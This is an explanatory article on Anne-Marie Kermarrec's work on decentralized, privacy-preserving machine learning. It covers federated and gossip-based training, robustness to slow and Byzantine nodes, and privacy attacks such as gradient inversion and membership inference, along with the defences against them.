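# Anne-Marie Kermarrec's research on decentralized and privacy-preserving machine learning

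## Training without pooling data, and why Kermarrec argues for it

Anne-Marie Kermarrec is a French computer scientist who heads the Scalable Computing Systems Laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Companies usually train machine-learning models by gathering everyone's data in a data centre. Her group designs ways for many computers to train one model together while each keeps its own data, often with no central server. She has also argued publicly that people should control their data and have an alternative to large technology companies.

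Kermarrec came to machine learning from distributed systems, the study of how separate computers work together over a network. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from Rennes in 1996, then posts in Amsterdam, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge and, from 2004 to 2015, at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Much of her work in those years concerned gossip protocols, in which each computer repeatedly passes what it has to a few others, usually chosen at random, and peer sampling, the service that supplies those random partners without a central directory. From 2008 to 2013 she led Gossple, a European Research Council project that applied gossip to personalization, the selection of content to suit each user. In 2015 she founded Mediego, a start-up that personalized content for online publishers. IRISA (2017), a computer science institute in Rennes, reported that she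 won an innovation award for transferring her research to the company. Choosing articles for readers is a machine-learning task that uses personal data, and a gossip protocol that carries models instead of messages is already a good part of a decentralized training system. She became a full professor at EPFL in January 2020 and has worked on such systems there since.

### Models, gradients and who holds the data

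A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. A small one has thousands of them and a large language model has billions. To train it, a computer takes a handful of examples (a mini-batch), measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and works out the gradient: for each parameter, how fast the error grows as that parameter grows. It then moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction. With x for the parameters, g for the gradient and γ for the size of the step, one gradient step is

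x ← x − γg

and training repeats it many thousands of times. Nothing in the rule requires the examples to sit on one machine, since a computer can just as well average gradients that came from several.

*FLEET* (Damaskinos, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2020), a paper Kermarrec co-wrote, describes the standard federated learning procedure, which Google did much to develop. A central server picks a group of phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns the result. Once enough results have arrived, typically a few hundred, the server combines them into a new model and discards any that arrive later. The data stay on the phones, but the procedure still requires someone to run the server.

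Decentralized learning removes the central server. In the version Kermarrec (2022) describes in *Frugal Decentralized Learning*, data remain where people produced them, each participant (or node) trains its own copy of the model, and the nodes exchange only parameters. The pattern of who sends to whom is called the topology. According to *Practical Federated Learning without a Server*, slides by Sharma (2025), one of Kermarrec's doctoral students, the federated server has a global view and an infrastructure cost, while the decentralized network scales and costs little to run.

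Both arrangements have trouble with uneven data. Most of the theory of training is simplest when each node's examples are a random sample of the whole, a condition called independent and identically distributed, or IID. Data on phones are non-IID, since one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. Researchers simulate this in experiments. Damaskinos and colleagues, for instance, sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits by digit, split them into equal pieces and gave each simulated user two, so a user might hold only threes and eights. Gradients from that user bias the model towards threes and eights, and gradients from other users have to correct the bias.

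### One round without a server

The standard method for decentralized training is D-PSGD, short for decentralized parallel stochastic gradient descent, which Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed. All nodes start from the same model and then work in rounds. In each round, a node

1. computes a gradient from a few of its own examples, at its current parameters;
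2. exchanges parameters with its neighbours and takes a weighted average of their models and its own;
3. applies its own gradient to that average.

For node i the whole round is

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ − γgᵢ

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j's model, and is zero when the two are not connected. The weights are symmetric and each node's weights add up to one. Suppose the nodes form a ring, every node gives a third of the weight to itself and to each neighbour, and the model has a single parameter. A node at 2.0 with neighbours at 1.1 and 2.3 averages to 1.8. If its gradient is 0.5 and the step size 0.1, it ends the round at 1.75. Its neighbours have meanwhile averaged with their own neighbours, so over many rounds every node's data influence every model, although no node ever talks to more than two others.

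A node can also apply its gradient first and average afterwards, and Lian and colleagues note that their analysis still holds in that order. Kermarrec's laboratory usually presents the round this way. For example, in de Vos's (2023) slides, *Decentralized Learning made Practical*, nodes train, share, receive and then aggregate.

Lian and colleagues proved that training without a central server converges at the same rate as training with one. With n nodes and K rounds, the error measure (the average squared size of the gradient, which falls to zero as the model settles) shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nK) in both cases. The busiest machine transmits far less without a server, because it communicates only with its neighbours rather than with all n nodes. In experiments on up to 112 GPUs, the decentralized method ran up to ten times faster than centralized versions when the network was slow.

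The guarantee starts only after a sufficient number of rounds, however, and the bound on that number is steep. It grows with the fifth power of n and with the square of

σ²/(1 − ρ) + 9ς²/(1 − √ρ)²

Here σ² is the noise from using a few examples at a time, ς² measures how far the nodes' data differ from one another, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is close to 1 when the topology spreads information slowly. Non-IID data and a sparse topology therefore make each other's effects worse. Much of the Lausanne group's later research tries to improve the topology. One example is Epidemic Learning, in which nodes change partners at random every round.

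Lian and colleagues wanted to make training faster. Their nodes either share a database or receive parts of one, and all wait for one another at the end of each round. Kermarrec's setting is harder because the data were never together and a phone may be slow or disconnect.

### FLeet

Her clearest public statements are about FLeet, an earlier and less radical system that won the best paper award at the Middleware conference in 2020. FLeet is federated, meaning a service provider runs a server that the phones report to.

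Standard federated learning uses a phone only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, which mostly means at night, so the model changes about once a day. That may be often enough for a keyboard's next-word predictor, but it is too slow for recommending news. If Bob reads the headlines at six, his clicks should improve what Alice sees at seven, but under the standard rules they reach the model long after she has stopped reading. FLeet lets phones train while people are using them. This creates two problems, drained batteries and late results, and the system has a component to address each.

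Before a phone starts work, I-Prof protects its battery by predicting how many examples it can process within a time limit and an energy limit. Computing time on a phone is proportional to the number of examples n, so time = αn, and the difficulty is estimating α. It varies widely between phones. In one benchmark, a Galaxy S10 did 51.4 billion operations a second and a Galaxy S6 did only 7.1 billion. α also drifts as a phone heats up. I-Prof first estimates it from the phone's memory, temperature and processor speed, using a regression on other phones. It then keeps a separate estimate for each phone model and corrects it whenever the prediction misses by more than a set tolerance. Dividing the time limit by α gives the size of the task. With a target of three seconds, 90% of about 280 tasks finished within 0.75 seconds of the target, compared with 2.7 seconds for MAUI, an older profiler.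 The corresponding errors for energy were 0.01% and 0.19% of the battery, though this test covered only five phones and 36 tasks.

The size of each phone's task also affects how well the model trains. Damaskinos and colleagues trained a model with ten strong workers, each computing on 128 examples at a time. When they added two weak workers that each computed on one example at a time, the noise from those two made training no better than with a single strong worker. FLeet's server can therefore refuse a phone whose contribution would be too small to help.

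AdaSGD, the rule by which the server applies gradients, handles late results. A phone that downloads the model, computes for a while and replies may find that the server has since updated the model τ times. The usual federated method discards such stale gradients, which wastes the battery power used to compute them. AdaSGD keeps them at a reduced weight of e^(−βτ), with β depending on how late results usually are. Its main competitor, DynSGD, uses 1/(τ + 1). In one of the paper's set-ups, both rules give a gradient that is six updates late a weight of 0.14, but at twelve updates late AdaSGD's weight is 0.02 and DynSGD's is 0.08. AdaSGD then divides the weight by a similarity score, which is low when the phone's data contain categories the model has rarely been trained on, and caps the result at one. This is meant to avoid ignoring people whose phones are slow and whose data are unusual.

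On non-IID handwritten digits, AdaSGD reached 80% accuracy 18.4% faster than DynSGD when gradients arrived an average of twelve updates late, and 14.4% faster when they arrived an average of six updates late. Plain federated averaging, which did not adjust for late gradients, failed to converge. These results are experimental, and the paper does not prove that AdaSGD converges.

The headline figure is a 2.3-fold gain in quality over standard federated learning, measured with a program that suggested five hashtags for each of 2.6 million tweets from the west coast of the United States over 13 days. Both versions made 24 updates a day, but the standard version made them all at the end of the day, while the other spread them over the hours. The gain therefore comes entirely from fresher updates, on a task where quality depends almost entirely on freshness. It would be a mistake to expect the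 same gain on a task such as classifying medical images.

Training used 0.036% of a smartphone battery per user per day, or 4 milliwatt-hours out of 11,000, but this figure covers only the computation, not the radio. The researchers measured it on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, because the software they used could not yet train on Android. Even the heaviest day took 44 milliwatt-hours, about 0.4% of the battery, so the conclusion that the computation uses little energy looks safe for a model this small (123,330 parameters).

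### The case she makes

EPFL's 2021 news article *FLeet* quotes Kermarrec on why training without pooling data is worthwhile. She makes four claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

Kermarrec's first argument is about entitlement. The data come from us, she argues, so "we should be able to decide what happens on our own devices". This is a claim about values, so it neither needs nor could have experimental proof. A system can put users' decisions into effect, and FLeet partly does so by keeping the raw data on the phone. But the user's control ends roughly when the update leaves the phone. The service provider runs the server, can set the limits on time and energy, and rejects phones whose data it does not need.

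Her second claim is that "you don't share raw data and that protects your privacy". Keeping raw data on the phone removes the most obvious danger, a central store that someone can sell, lose or search. But FLeet's server still receives gradients and a count of how many examples the phone holds in each category. The FLeet paper acknowledges that these counts may leak information, and a provider can turn them off. Gradients and models can also reveal training data, a problem her group has since spent much of its effort on.

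Kermarrec's boldest argument of the four, and the easiest to check, is about computing power. She said that all our phones put together begin to "match the likes of Google".

The final argument is that systems like FLeet would give people an alternative to the big companies "if they want it". The article calls FLeet a prototype and leaves both a usable product and security against attacks for later. Since somebody must run FLeet's server, the system mainly gives a smaller provider, perhaps a newspaper, a way to offer personalization without collecting its readers' histories. Readers who trust no provider would need training without a server, so her later research supports this argument better than FLeet did.

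In 2022, Kermarrec told a conference on parallel computing that people will adopt fully decentralized learning only if its designers make it frugal, limiting communication and energy use while still ensuring that training converges. She saw promise in adapting the topology to make up for uneven data, and in exploiting redundancy in data and computation so that nodes share less. This position is more guarded than the one about Google, and arguably better, because pooled processors are of little use if the nodes spend their time and battery power sending models to each other. She has continued to speak on the subject, giving a keynote in Lyon on 27 June 2025 that CNRS's *Program* lists as "Opportunities and Challenges on Distributed Learning".

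### Phones against data centres

FLeet's experiments provide little evidence for or against the claim that phones together could match Google. They used 40 phones, and Damaskinos and colleagues explicitly set aside questions about the network and scalability.

The claim has some basis in raw arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does roughly a thousand trillion operations a second at the reduced precision common in training. About 20,000 Galaxy S10s would match one H100, and a billion would match about 50,000. The largest companies now own several times that many chips, but a billion phones would still provide substantial computing power. The comparison is crude because the phone and H100 figures use different precisions and newer phones are faster.

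Making many devices work as one computer is hard because, in FLeet and D-PSGD, every node holds a complete copy of the model and sends something of the same size in each exchange. FLeet's hashtag model takes up about half a megabyte, and downloading it and uploading a gradient over 4G takes 1.1 seconds by the paper's estimate. If that time grew in proportion to model size, one exchange would take two and a half hours for a language model with one billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and more than three months for one with a trillion, the scale of the largest open models. The trillion-parameter model would also fill two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for any phone to load. Faster networks and compression would cut the times a great deal, but the trillion-parameter case would still be far from practical.

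People who work on collaborative training acknowledge the gap. NETYS's *Collaborative Learning in the Age of LLMs*, a keynote abstract that names no speaker, calls existing collaborative methods infeasible for large language models because the models are orders of magnitude bigger than those the methods were designed for. But it expresses hope that ordinary hardware, including phones, will one day widen access. Two companies that want to spread training out describe a similar starting point. Flower (2025) writes of computing power "concentrated in specialized data centers", and Pluralis' *Protocol Learning* describes massive clusters of GPUs in one place.

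Progress has come mostly on machines more powerful than phones. Flower's Photon system trains language models across organizations that own GPUs, such as universities and companies, without their sharing private data. Volunteers' computers can also be used. *Crash-recovery during decentralized training of an LLM* describes GWTF, a system that reroutes work when a volunteer's machine drops out, and reports training times up to 45% shorter on models resembling GPT and LLaMA. Both systems weaken the assumption that training requires a single company's data centre, but they give little support to the idea that people could train a rival to Google's models on their phones.

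A more realistic use of phones may be fine-tuning, in which nodes adjust a trained model with their own data. But the participants then start from a model that somebody else trained, very likely in a data centre, so they have less of the independence Kermarrec had in mind.

Her own recent work addresses communication between nodes. *Mosaic Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, including Kermarrec, 2026) splits each model into fragments that travel through the network separately, which spreads information more widely without increasing communication. This is a useful gain for the small and medium models her group usually trains. But each node must still hold and train the whole model, and phones are far from able to do that with the largest language models.

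## How models spread between random partners, and what disrupts them

In D-PSGD, each node keeps the same neighbours throughout training, so a bad topology never improves. If only two links join the two halves of a network, for example, each half learns slowly from the other. Epidemic Learning avoids this by having every node choose new partners at random in every round. *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023), which Kermarrec wrote with five others, proves how fast the method converges and tests it on 96 nodes.

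### One round of Epidemic Learning

In each round, a node

1. takes a gradient step on its own data, which turns its model xᵢ into yᵢ = xᵢ − γgᵢ;
2. sends yᵢ to s other nodes;
3. averages yᵢ with every model it has received, giving them all equal weight.

If Sᵢ is the set of nodes whose models reached node i, and |Sᵢ| is their number, the new model is

xᵢ ← (yᵢ + Σⱼ yⱼ) / (|Sᵢ| + 1), with the sum over all j in Sᵢ

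The method has two versions. In EL-Oracle, every node has exactly s partners in each round and exchanges models with each of them. In EL-Local, each node picks its own s recipients, which need not send anything back, so it always sends s models but may receive more or fewer.

This imbalance can shift the average. Suppose s = 1 and nodes A, B and C hold 0, 3 and 6 after their gradient steps. A sends to B, B to C, and C to B. A receives nothing and stays at 0. B averages 3, 0 and 6 and stays at 3. C averages 6 and 3 and moves to 4.5. The mean falls from 3 to 2.5 because A's value keeps its full weight at A and also gets a one-third weight at B. If B sends to A instead of C, C receives nothing and the mean rises to 3.5. This draw is equally likely. The shifts cancel out over all possible draws, so EL-Local preserves the mean only in expectation. EL-Oracle preserves it exactly in every round.

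With realistic values of s, the imbalance is mild. If 96 nodes each send to seven others, a node receives no models in fewer than one round in a thousand. In a simulation of 10,000 nodes with s = 13, nodes received fewer than 22 models in 99% of rounds.

### The proof and the experiment

The theorem bounds the average squared size of the gradient, as Lian and colleagues did for D-PSGD, but it measures this at each node's own model and not only at the average of all models. Leaving out constants, after T rounds the bound is

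1/√(nT) + 1/∛(sT²) + 1/T

The term 1/√(nT), which also appears in D-PSGD's bound, means that more nodes make training proportionally faster. The term 1/∛(sT²) arises because each node averages with only a few partners, and it dominates early on. The two terms are equal when T = n³/s², so the full benefit of n nodes appears after O(n³/s²) transient rounds, compared with O(n³) in the best earlier bound. Doubling the number of recipients, s, cuts the bound to a quarter but doubles the communication per round.

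These are upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not prove that a method is faster. With 96 nodes and s = 7, n³ is about 885,000 and n³/s² is about 18,000, while the experiment lasted 3,000 rounds. If we ignore the unknown constants, the experiment ended long before the theorem guarantees the full speed-up. It therefore provides separate evidence about practical performance but does not confirm the rate.

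The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and spread the photographs very unevenly across the nodes. They compared Epidemic Learning with two fixed topologies and with a network in which all nodes exchange models in every round.

| Topology | Best accuracy | Data each node sent to reach 64.32% |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes exchange | 68.67% | 30.54 GiB |
| EL-Oracle, s = 7 | 66.56% | 4.12 GiB |
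| EL-Local, s = 7 | 66.14% | 4.37 GiB |
| Fixed, 7 neighbours | 64.32% | 7.03 GiB |
| Fixed, 8 neighbours (EquiStatic) | 62.72% | never reached it |

EL-Oracle closed about half of the accuracy gap between the fixed seven-neighbour topology and exchanging with everyone, and it matched the fixed topology's best result with 1.7 times less communication. This improvement is solid but much smaller than the 49-fold fall in the theoretical bound. EL-Local did almost as well, and its result matters more for Kermarrec's purposes because, unlike EL-Oracle, it didn't rely on a central coordinator to draw the topology each round.

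### Where random partners come from

EL-Local needs no coordinator, but in the experiment every node started with a complete list of the others. Both versions also assume that any node can reach any other. This assumption is reasonable in a data centre but less so for phones, because home routers and mobile networks often block incoming connections. De Vos and colleagues argue that training should survive some missing links as long as the network does not split, which is plausible, but they do not test this experimentally.

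A complete list also goes out of date as nodes come and go. Peer sampling avoids this with a short list that keeps changing. The paper cites one such design, a gossip-based sampler from 2007 that Kermarrec co-wrote. Such samplers worked well in practice, but it was unclear how quickly, if at all, their lists became truly random.

Kermarrec wrote *PeerSwap* (2024) with Rachid Guerraoui, another EPFL specialist in distributed systems, and three colleagues. It proves that a simple protocol gives each node a random sample of the others after a time that depends on the network's size and connectivity. Two adjacent nodes periodically swap their entire neighbourhoods, so the pattern of links stays the same while the nodes move around it. Epidemic Learning's theorem has a stronger requirement, a fresh random draw in every round, and a real deployment would have to swap often enough between rounds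 to come close to that.

Even with perfect sampling, training can suffer from uneven data, slow or absent nodes, and Byzantine nodes, which may behave arbitrarily and send false models. Researchers call a system "robust" if it copes with any one of these problems, so a "robust" system may not cope with the other two.

### Uneven data

Epidemic Learning helps most when data are spread unevenly across nodes. With a more even split of CIFAR-10, it performed almost the same as the fixed seven-neighbour topology, and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, EL-Oracle gained only 0.2 points. The theorem assumes a limit on how much the nodes' data differ, and EL-Local's bound has an extra error term that grows with that difference and shrinks as s rises.

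After any round of partial averaging, nodes that received models from different partners still hold different models. Plexus eliminates these differences by returning to federated learning and rotating the server's job among the nodes. For each round, every node combines each identifier on its list of participants with the round number, applies the same hash function (a fixed scrambling rule), and sorts the results. The first s nodes form the round's sample, so nodes with the same list get the same sample without exchanging messages. The sampled nodes train, and the one with the fastest connection averages their models and sends the result to the next sample.

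Sharma and five co-authors, including Kermarrec, simulated Plexus on up to 1,000 nodes with speeds taken from real phones. Plexus reached the target accuracy 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than the best of the decentralized baselines, D-PSGD and gossip learning, with 15.8 to 292 times less communication and 30.5 to 77.9 times less training work. Much of the reduction in training work probably comes from leaving most nodes idle, since only 13 trained in each round. The baselines did not include Epidemic Learning, so we can't tell from this study which of the group's two methods is better. Plexus also requires one phone to receive and send every model in the round, which becomes a bottleneck as models grow.

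Mosaic Learning (February 2026) keeps Epidemic Learning's random exchanges but splits each model into K fragments and sends each fragment to its own random set of nodes. Each node averages its own copy of a fragment with the copies it has received. When K = 1, the method is the same as Epidemic Learning. Biswas and colleagues report accuracy up to 12 percentage points higher than Epidemic Learning's when data are spread very unevenly across nodes. There was little or no gain when data were spread evenly, and none in film recommendation.

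The 12 points refer to the average accuracy of the individual nodes' models. When the researchers tested a single model merged from all the nodes' models, fragmentation made no difference. Fragments therefore seem to help by bringing weaker nodes closer to the rest, which is valuable when each person uses the model on their own device. The theory does not yet explain this, as the general theorem shows only that Mosaic Learning's worst-case rate matches Epidemic Learning's. In simulations of a simplified setting with quadratic losses, models agreed faster as K rose, but in the image experiments the distance between models grew slightly while accuracy improved.

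### Slow and absent nodes

D-PSGD and Epidemic Learning both work in synchronized rounds, so one straggler, a node that computes or communicates slowly, can hold up the rest. Asynchronous methods let each node go at its own pace, but models sent over a slow connection still arrive stale. FLeet gave late gradients less weight. *Boosting Asynchronous Decentralized Learning with Model Fragmentation* (Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024) introduced DivShare, which is designed to get at least part of each model through on time.

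After training, a DivShare node cuts its model into fragments, typically ten, and queues each one for six random recipients in shuffled order. It sends them while it computes its next update. When that update is ready, the node discards whatever is still in the queue and starts again with new fragments. A node whose connection is too slow to send everything therefore contributes a random part of its current model instead of a complete but outdated copy.

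In tests on 60 nodes, with 15 of them communicating five times more slowly than the others, DivShare reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 3.9 times faster than AD-PSGD, an established asynchronous method. When 30 nodes were slow, AD-PSGD never reached that accuracy. DivShare had a smaller lead on measured network speeds between ten Amazon data-centre regions, where it reached the target 35.6% faster than the baselines. When no nodes were slow, cutting the model into much smaller pieces slowed training because the extra messages clogged the network. Biswas and colleagues also proved that DivShare converges despite delays if nodes compute at the same speed, stay online and follow the protocol. The evidence is therefore good for slow connections, but it does not cover slow processors or phones that go offline.

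Plexus does a little more to handle slow nodes, because its aggregator moves on once 80% of the sample has replied. *Decentralized Learning Made Practical with Client Sampling* (2023), an early version of the Plexus paper, described the design as also handling unavailable nodes and churn, the constant arrival and departure of participants. But the 2025 version assumes that all nodes stay online and leaves churn to future work.

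Legheraba, Galkiewicz and colleagues (2026) at Sorbonne University tested what happens when nodes leave the network. In their system, *HEAL*, 100 nodes elect five hubs that average everyone's models. When the researchers disconnected all five hubs at once, the network quickly elected new ones and accuracy barely fell. Replacing 10% of the nodes in every cycle lowered accuracy slightly until the replacements stopped. The paper's general claim that HEAL is more accurate than Epidemic Learning is less convincing. HEAL was ahead on handwritten digits, at 96.9% against 91.1%, but the final figures for spam detection put Epidemic Learning ahead, at 95.5% against 90.0%.

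Mathieu, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Stream Learning*, removed the 30% of nodes with the most accurate models, permanently and all at once. Their simplest protocol sends a random neighbour whichever part of the model a node has trained least. In every fully connected network they tried, it matched or outperformed an established protocol with more elaborate scheduling, by up to 5.5%. This suggests that sending fragments to random neighbours can still work after many nodes are lost, although the models were simple classifiers and the comparison did not include DivShare or Mosaic Learning.

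An adversary who chooses which nodes fail, and when, can do more damage than random failures. In an EPFL thesis that Kermarrec and Guerraoui co-supervised, Kucherenko (2024) designed an adversary that crashes some processes and delays others' messages in response to how the protocol unfolds. It provably forces all-to-all gossip, in which every node's message must reach every other node, to either run slowly or send many messages, which stops it from scaling. The result does not carry over directly to Epidemic Learning, where training can continue even if many models never reach most nodes. It also does not cover false messages, since the adversary only crashes nodes and delays messages.

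### Byzantine nodes

Plain averaging does not protect against false values. If C in the earlier example sends B the value 6,000 instead of 6, B ends the round at 2,001. Epidemic Learning, Plexus and DivShare offer no protection against this, and the Plexus and DivShare papers acknowledge it.

Much of EPFL's research on the problem comes from Guerraoui's group. His publication list, EPFL's *Rachid Guerraoui*, includes a 2024 book on robust machine learning and a paper on Byzantine-robust federated learning. The group's main method for training without a server is MoNNA, from *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022). A MoNNA node averages only the received models nearest to its own, so B would discard the 6,000. It also smooths its gradients over time, which makes honest models vary less and false ones easier to detect. The method provably tolerates faults in up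 to a fifth of the nodes, and the extra gradient computation grows only in proportion to the share of faulty nodes.

Farhadkhani's (2025) thesis, *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, which Guerraoui supervised, presents MoNNA for robustness and Epidemic Learning for speed. These methods address separate problems, so Epidemic Learning should not be credited with MoNNA's robustness guarantee.

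In Epidemic Learning, the sender chooses the recipients, so a Byzantine node can ignore the limit s and send its model to everybody. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), a paper with the same title as the thesis, has each node request models from s random others instead. In a network of 100 nodes with s = 7, a Byzantine node then reaches about seven others per round instead of 99. But if 20 of the 100 nodes are Byzantine, about 3% of random samples of seven still have a Byzantine majority, which would affect two or three honest nodes in every round. The nodes therefore also need a robust way to combine the models they receive, and a sample large enough to make such majorities rare.

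When data are uneven, rules that discard outliers can also reject honest nodes, because a node with unusual data looks like an outlier too. An attacker can exploit this by keeping its false models within the normal spread. In *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on search ranking, with 20 malicious nodes out of 100. In one setting, two of three statistical defences did worse than no defence, and the third did about the same.

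Their alternative, RankGuard, is Kermarrec's most direct contribution to this problem. Each node tests an incoming model on its own history of searches and clicks, after correcting for people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top. For each past search it computes how much better the new model explains the clicks than its current one does. It then turns the average improvement into a statistic t, which is larger when the improvement is consistent and the history long, and mixes the two models:

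new model = (1 − α) × own model + α × received model, with α = 1/(1 + e^(−4t))

The weight ranges from near zero for a clearly worse model to near one for a clearly better one. Without a defence, malicious nodes that trained on reversed clicks cut ranking quality from 0.42 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With RankGuard, ranking quality was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for nodes that trained alone. An attacker who knew a user's click history could still make RankGuard worse than training alone. Testing each model on a random fifth of the history largely solved this, but only once users had built up 80 to 150 searches.

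These results come from simulated clicks. The approach suits search ranking particularly well because a user's past clicks are a fair test of what that user wants. It might work less well for a shared image classifier, because a node that has seen only threes and eights could reject a model that is slightly worse on those digits but much better on all the others.

Two other papers from 2026 try to strengthen the general guarantees. Robust averaging usually leaves a permanent error, because the averaging rule is biased and some malicious influence gets through. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* adds a statistical procedure for identifying the Byzantine machines, after which training can converge exactly. *Giskard* addresses the difficulty of checking models that nodes keep private. It replaces the average of each parameter with the median, which nodes can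 find by repeatedly counting how many of them hold a value below some threshold, without revealing the values. The protocol tolerates up to a quarter of the nodes being Byzantine, and its design scales to millions of participants.

All of these limits are fractions of the nodes in the network, and in an open network one person may be able to register thousands of nodes. Gregoriadis and colleagues do not consider such attacks and assume that the peer sampler returns an unbiased selection. If attackers can flood the sampler with their own nodes, an honest node may be paired mostly with malicious ones, however carefully it averages their models. A hospital consortium can prevent this by controlling who joins. A public network of phones, which is closer to what Kermarrec has argued for, would need another way to limit how many nodes one person can run.

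## What shared models reveal, and how Shatter hides them in pieces

An honest-but-curious node trains, sends and averages models as instructed, but it also examines every model it receives for traces of other people's data. Keeping raw data on the device, which Kermarrec said in 2021 protects privacy, does not prevent this. Her group's main answer is Shatter, which Biswas, Even and colleagues (2024) built on Epidemic Learning in *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*. Kermarrec is one of the paper's seven authors.

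### Three attacks

In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was used to train a model it received from another node. It runs the record through the model and measures the loss, meaning how wrong the prediction is. Models usually do better on examples they trained on, so a low loss suggests that the record was one of them. The attacker learns only whether the record was used, but if the model came from a cancer clinic, that may reveal that the patient has cancer. Researchers often score the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record, which is 50% for guessing.

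Gradient inversion recovers the training examples themselves. The attacker needs a gradient and the parameters at which the victim computed it. Starting from an arbitrary image, the attacker computes the gradient it would produce and adjusts the pixels until that gradient matches the victim's. In decentralized learning, the victim sends y = x − γg rather than the gradient g, so the attacker must know x, the model the victim started from, to recover g. This is easy in the first round, when all nodes usually start from the same model, and near the end of training, when their models are almost identical.

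The linkability attack matters only when a system hides who sent what. The attacker has a model, or part of one, from an unknown sender, along with the training sets of all the nodes (or close imitations). It computes the model's loss on each set and names the owner of the set with the lowest loss as the sender. An attacker would rarely know this much in practice, so this is a severe test of anonymity.

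Biswas and colleagues demonstrated gradient inversion on 100 nodes, each training a small image classifier on 16 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. After one round, every node attacked the models it had received. Many of the reconstructed photographs closely resembled the originals.

They then repeated the attack with nodes that sent only an eighth of each update. When nodes chose the eighth with the largest gradients, a common way to save bandwidth, the reconstructed pictures were worse, but their contents were still recognizable. When nodes chose an eighth at random, the pictures were too blurred to interpret, and their measured distance from the originals was nearly three times as large. The largest gradients are the most useful to the attacker because the photographs influenced them most.

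### Does removing the server help?

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) argued in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that removing the server does not improve privacy, although many papers on decentralized learning had assumed it does. Like Kermarrec, they work at EPFL, but in a different laboratory.

In federated learning, they argue, an ordinary participant sees only the global model, which averages everyone's contributions. In D-PSGD, it sees each neighbour's own model, which depends mostly on data from nearby nodes. In a chain of nodes that average equally with their neighbours, the node at the end gives its neighbour's update a weight of 1/2 and an update from four links away a weight of only 1/54. Membership inference therefore works better on a neighbour's model than on a global one until all the models are the same.

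Adding neighbours dilutes each model's contribution to the average but gives a curious node more models to compare. Suppose a victim averages with only the attacker and one other node, and the three models are 3, 1 and 2. If the attacker receives the third node's model, it can calculate that the victim will start the next round at 2. When the victim sends 1.9, the attacker subtracts 2 to get the gradient step, −0.1. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that a participant with enough connections is as powerful as a curious federated server, and that a network may contain many such participants.

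They add that their attacks also work when the topology changes. This is true of membership inference, which needs only one model. Recovering a gradient mid-training is much harder in Epidemic Learning, because the attacker must receive the victim's model in two consecutive rounds, along with every model the victim averaged in between. With 96 nodes that each send to seven random others, the odds of this are roughly one in 150,000 for a given victim and round. The attacker cannot improve these odds by choosing its neighbours, because senders pick the recipients. The first round is still exposed, however, as the photographs showed.

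Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, replied that the comparison should be with a server nobody can trust. They measured leakage by mutual information, which is how much observing one quantity reveals about another. A curious server sees every node's gradient, while a curious node sees only its neighbours', so in their model the average leakage to a node is the server's multiplied by the share of node pairs that are connected. With 100 nodes and eight neighbours each, it would be about 8% of the server's. Gradient inversion on ten nodes also showed less leakage in decentralized learning. Under secure aggregation, a masking method that shows the recipient only a sum, federated learning leaks less because its sum covers more people. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*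 (2024) concluded that another family of decentralized algorithms leaks at most as much as federated learning.

Much of this dispute is about whom people trust. If the server is honest, removing it lets neighbours see individual models they would otherwise have seen only in an average. Removing a dishonest server replaces one party that can observe everyone with many that can each observe a few participants. Ji and colleagues are right that Pasquini and colleagues relied on a single, simple membership attack, and two such attacks gave inconsistent results in Ji and colleagues' own tests. But their complaint that the earlier work assumes an honest server is only partly fair, since Pasquini and colleagues also compare a decentralized participant with a curious server.

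The 8% also covers only what neighbours send directly, and an attacker can learn about more distant nodes by collecting messages over several rounds. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) treats each message as an equation whose unknowns are other nodes' private values. For example, three nodes in a line might average their values with weights of one third. The attacker at one end holds 1, and its neighbour sends it 2 in one round and 3 in the next. If c is the far node's initial value, then (1 + 2 + c)/3 = 3, so the attacker can work out that c is 6 even though the far node never sent it anything.

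In training, gradients change from round to round, so the equations no longer have an exact solution. El Mrini and colleagues assume that each node's gradient is roughly constant and find the values that fit best. On a line of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end, they reconstructed recognisable images from up to 28 links away. The conditions favoured the attacker because each node held a single image, the model was very simple and close to convergence, and the attacker knew the whole topology and all the weights. The attack extends to changing topologies only if the attacker knows the weights in every round, and an ordinary node in Epidemic Learning does not know them. Still, the experiment shows that distance is not a reliable defence.

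*When Topology Betrays Privacy*, published in September 2026, presents reconstruction attacks on secure aggregation in decentralized networks. Secure aggregation is supposed to let each recipient learn only a sum.

Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful evidence for Kermarrec's designs in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, because they tested changing topologies directly. They simulated up to 150 nodes and changed their neighbours using PeerSwap, the sampler Kermarrec co-designed. The attacker could see every node's model, and each node had two neighbours. In the worst case across four datasets, the attack found 91.8% of training records with fixed neighbours and 20.3% with changing ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of outside records. The models with changing neighbours were also more accurate. Better mixing seems to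 explain both results, since a model combined with many others retains less that is specific to its owner's data.

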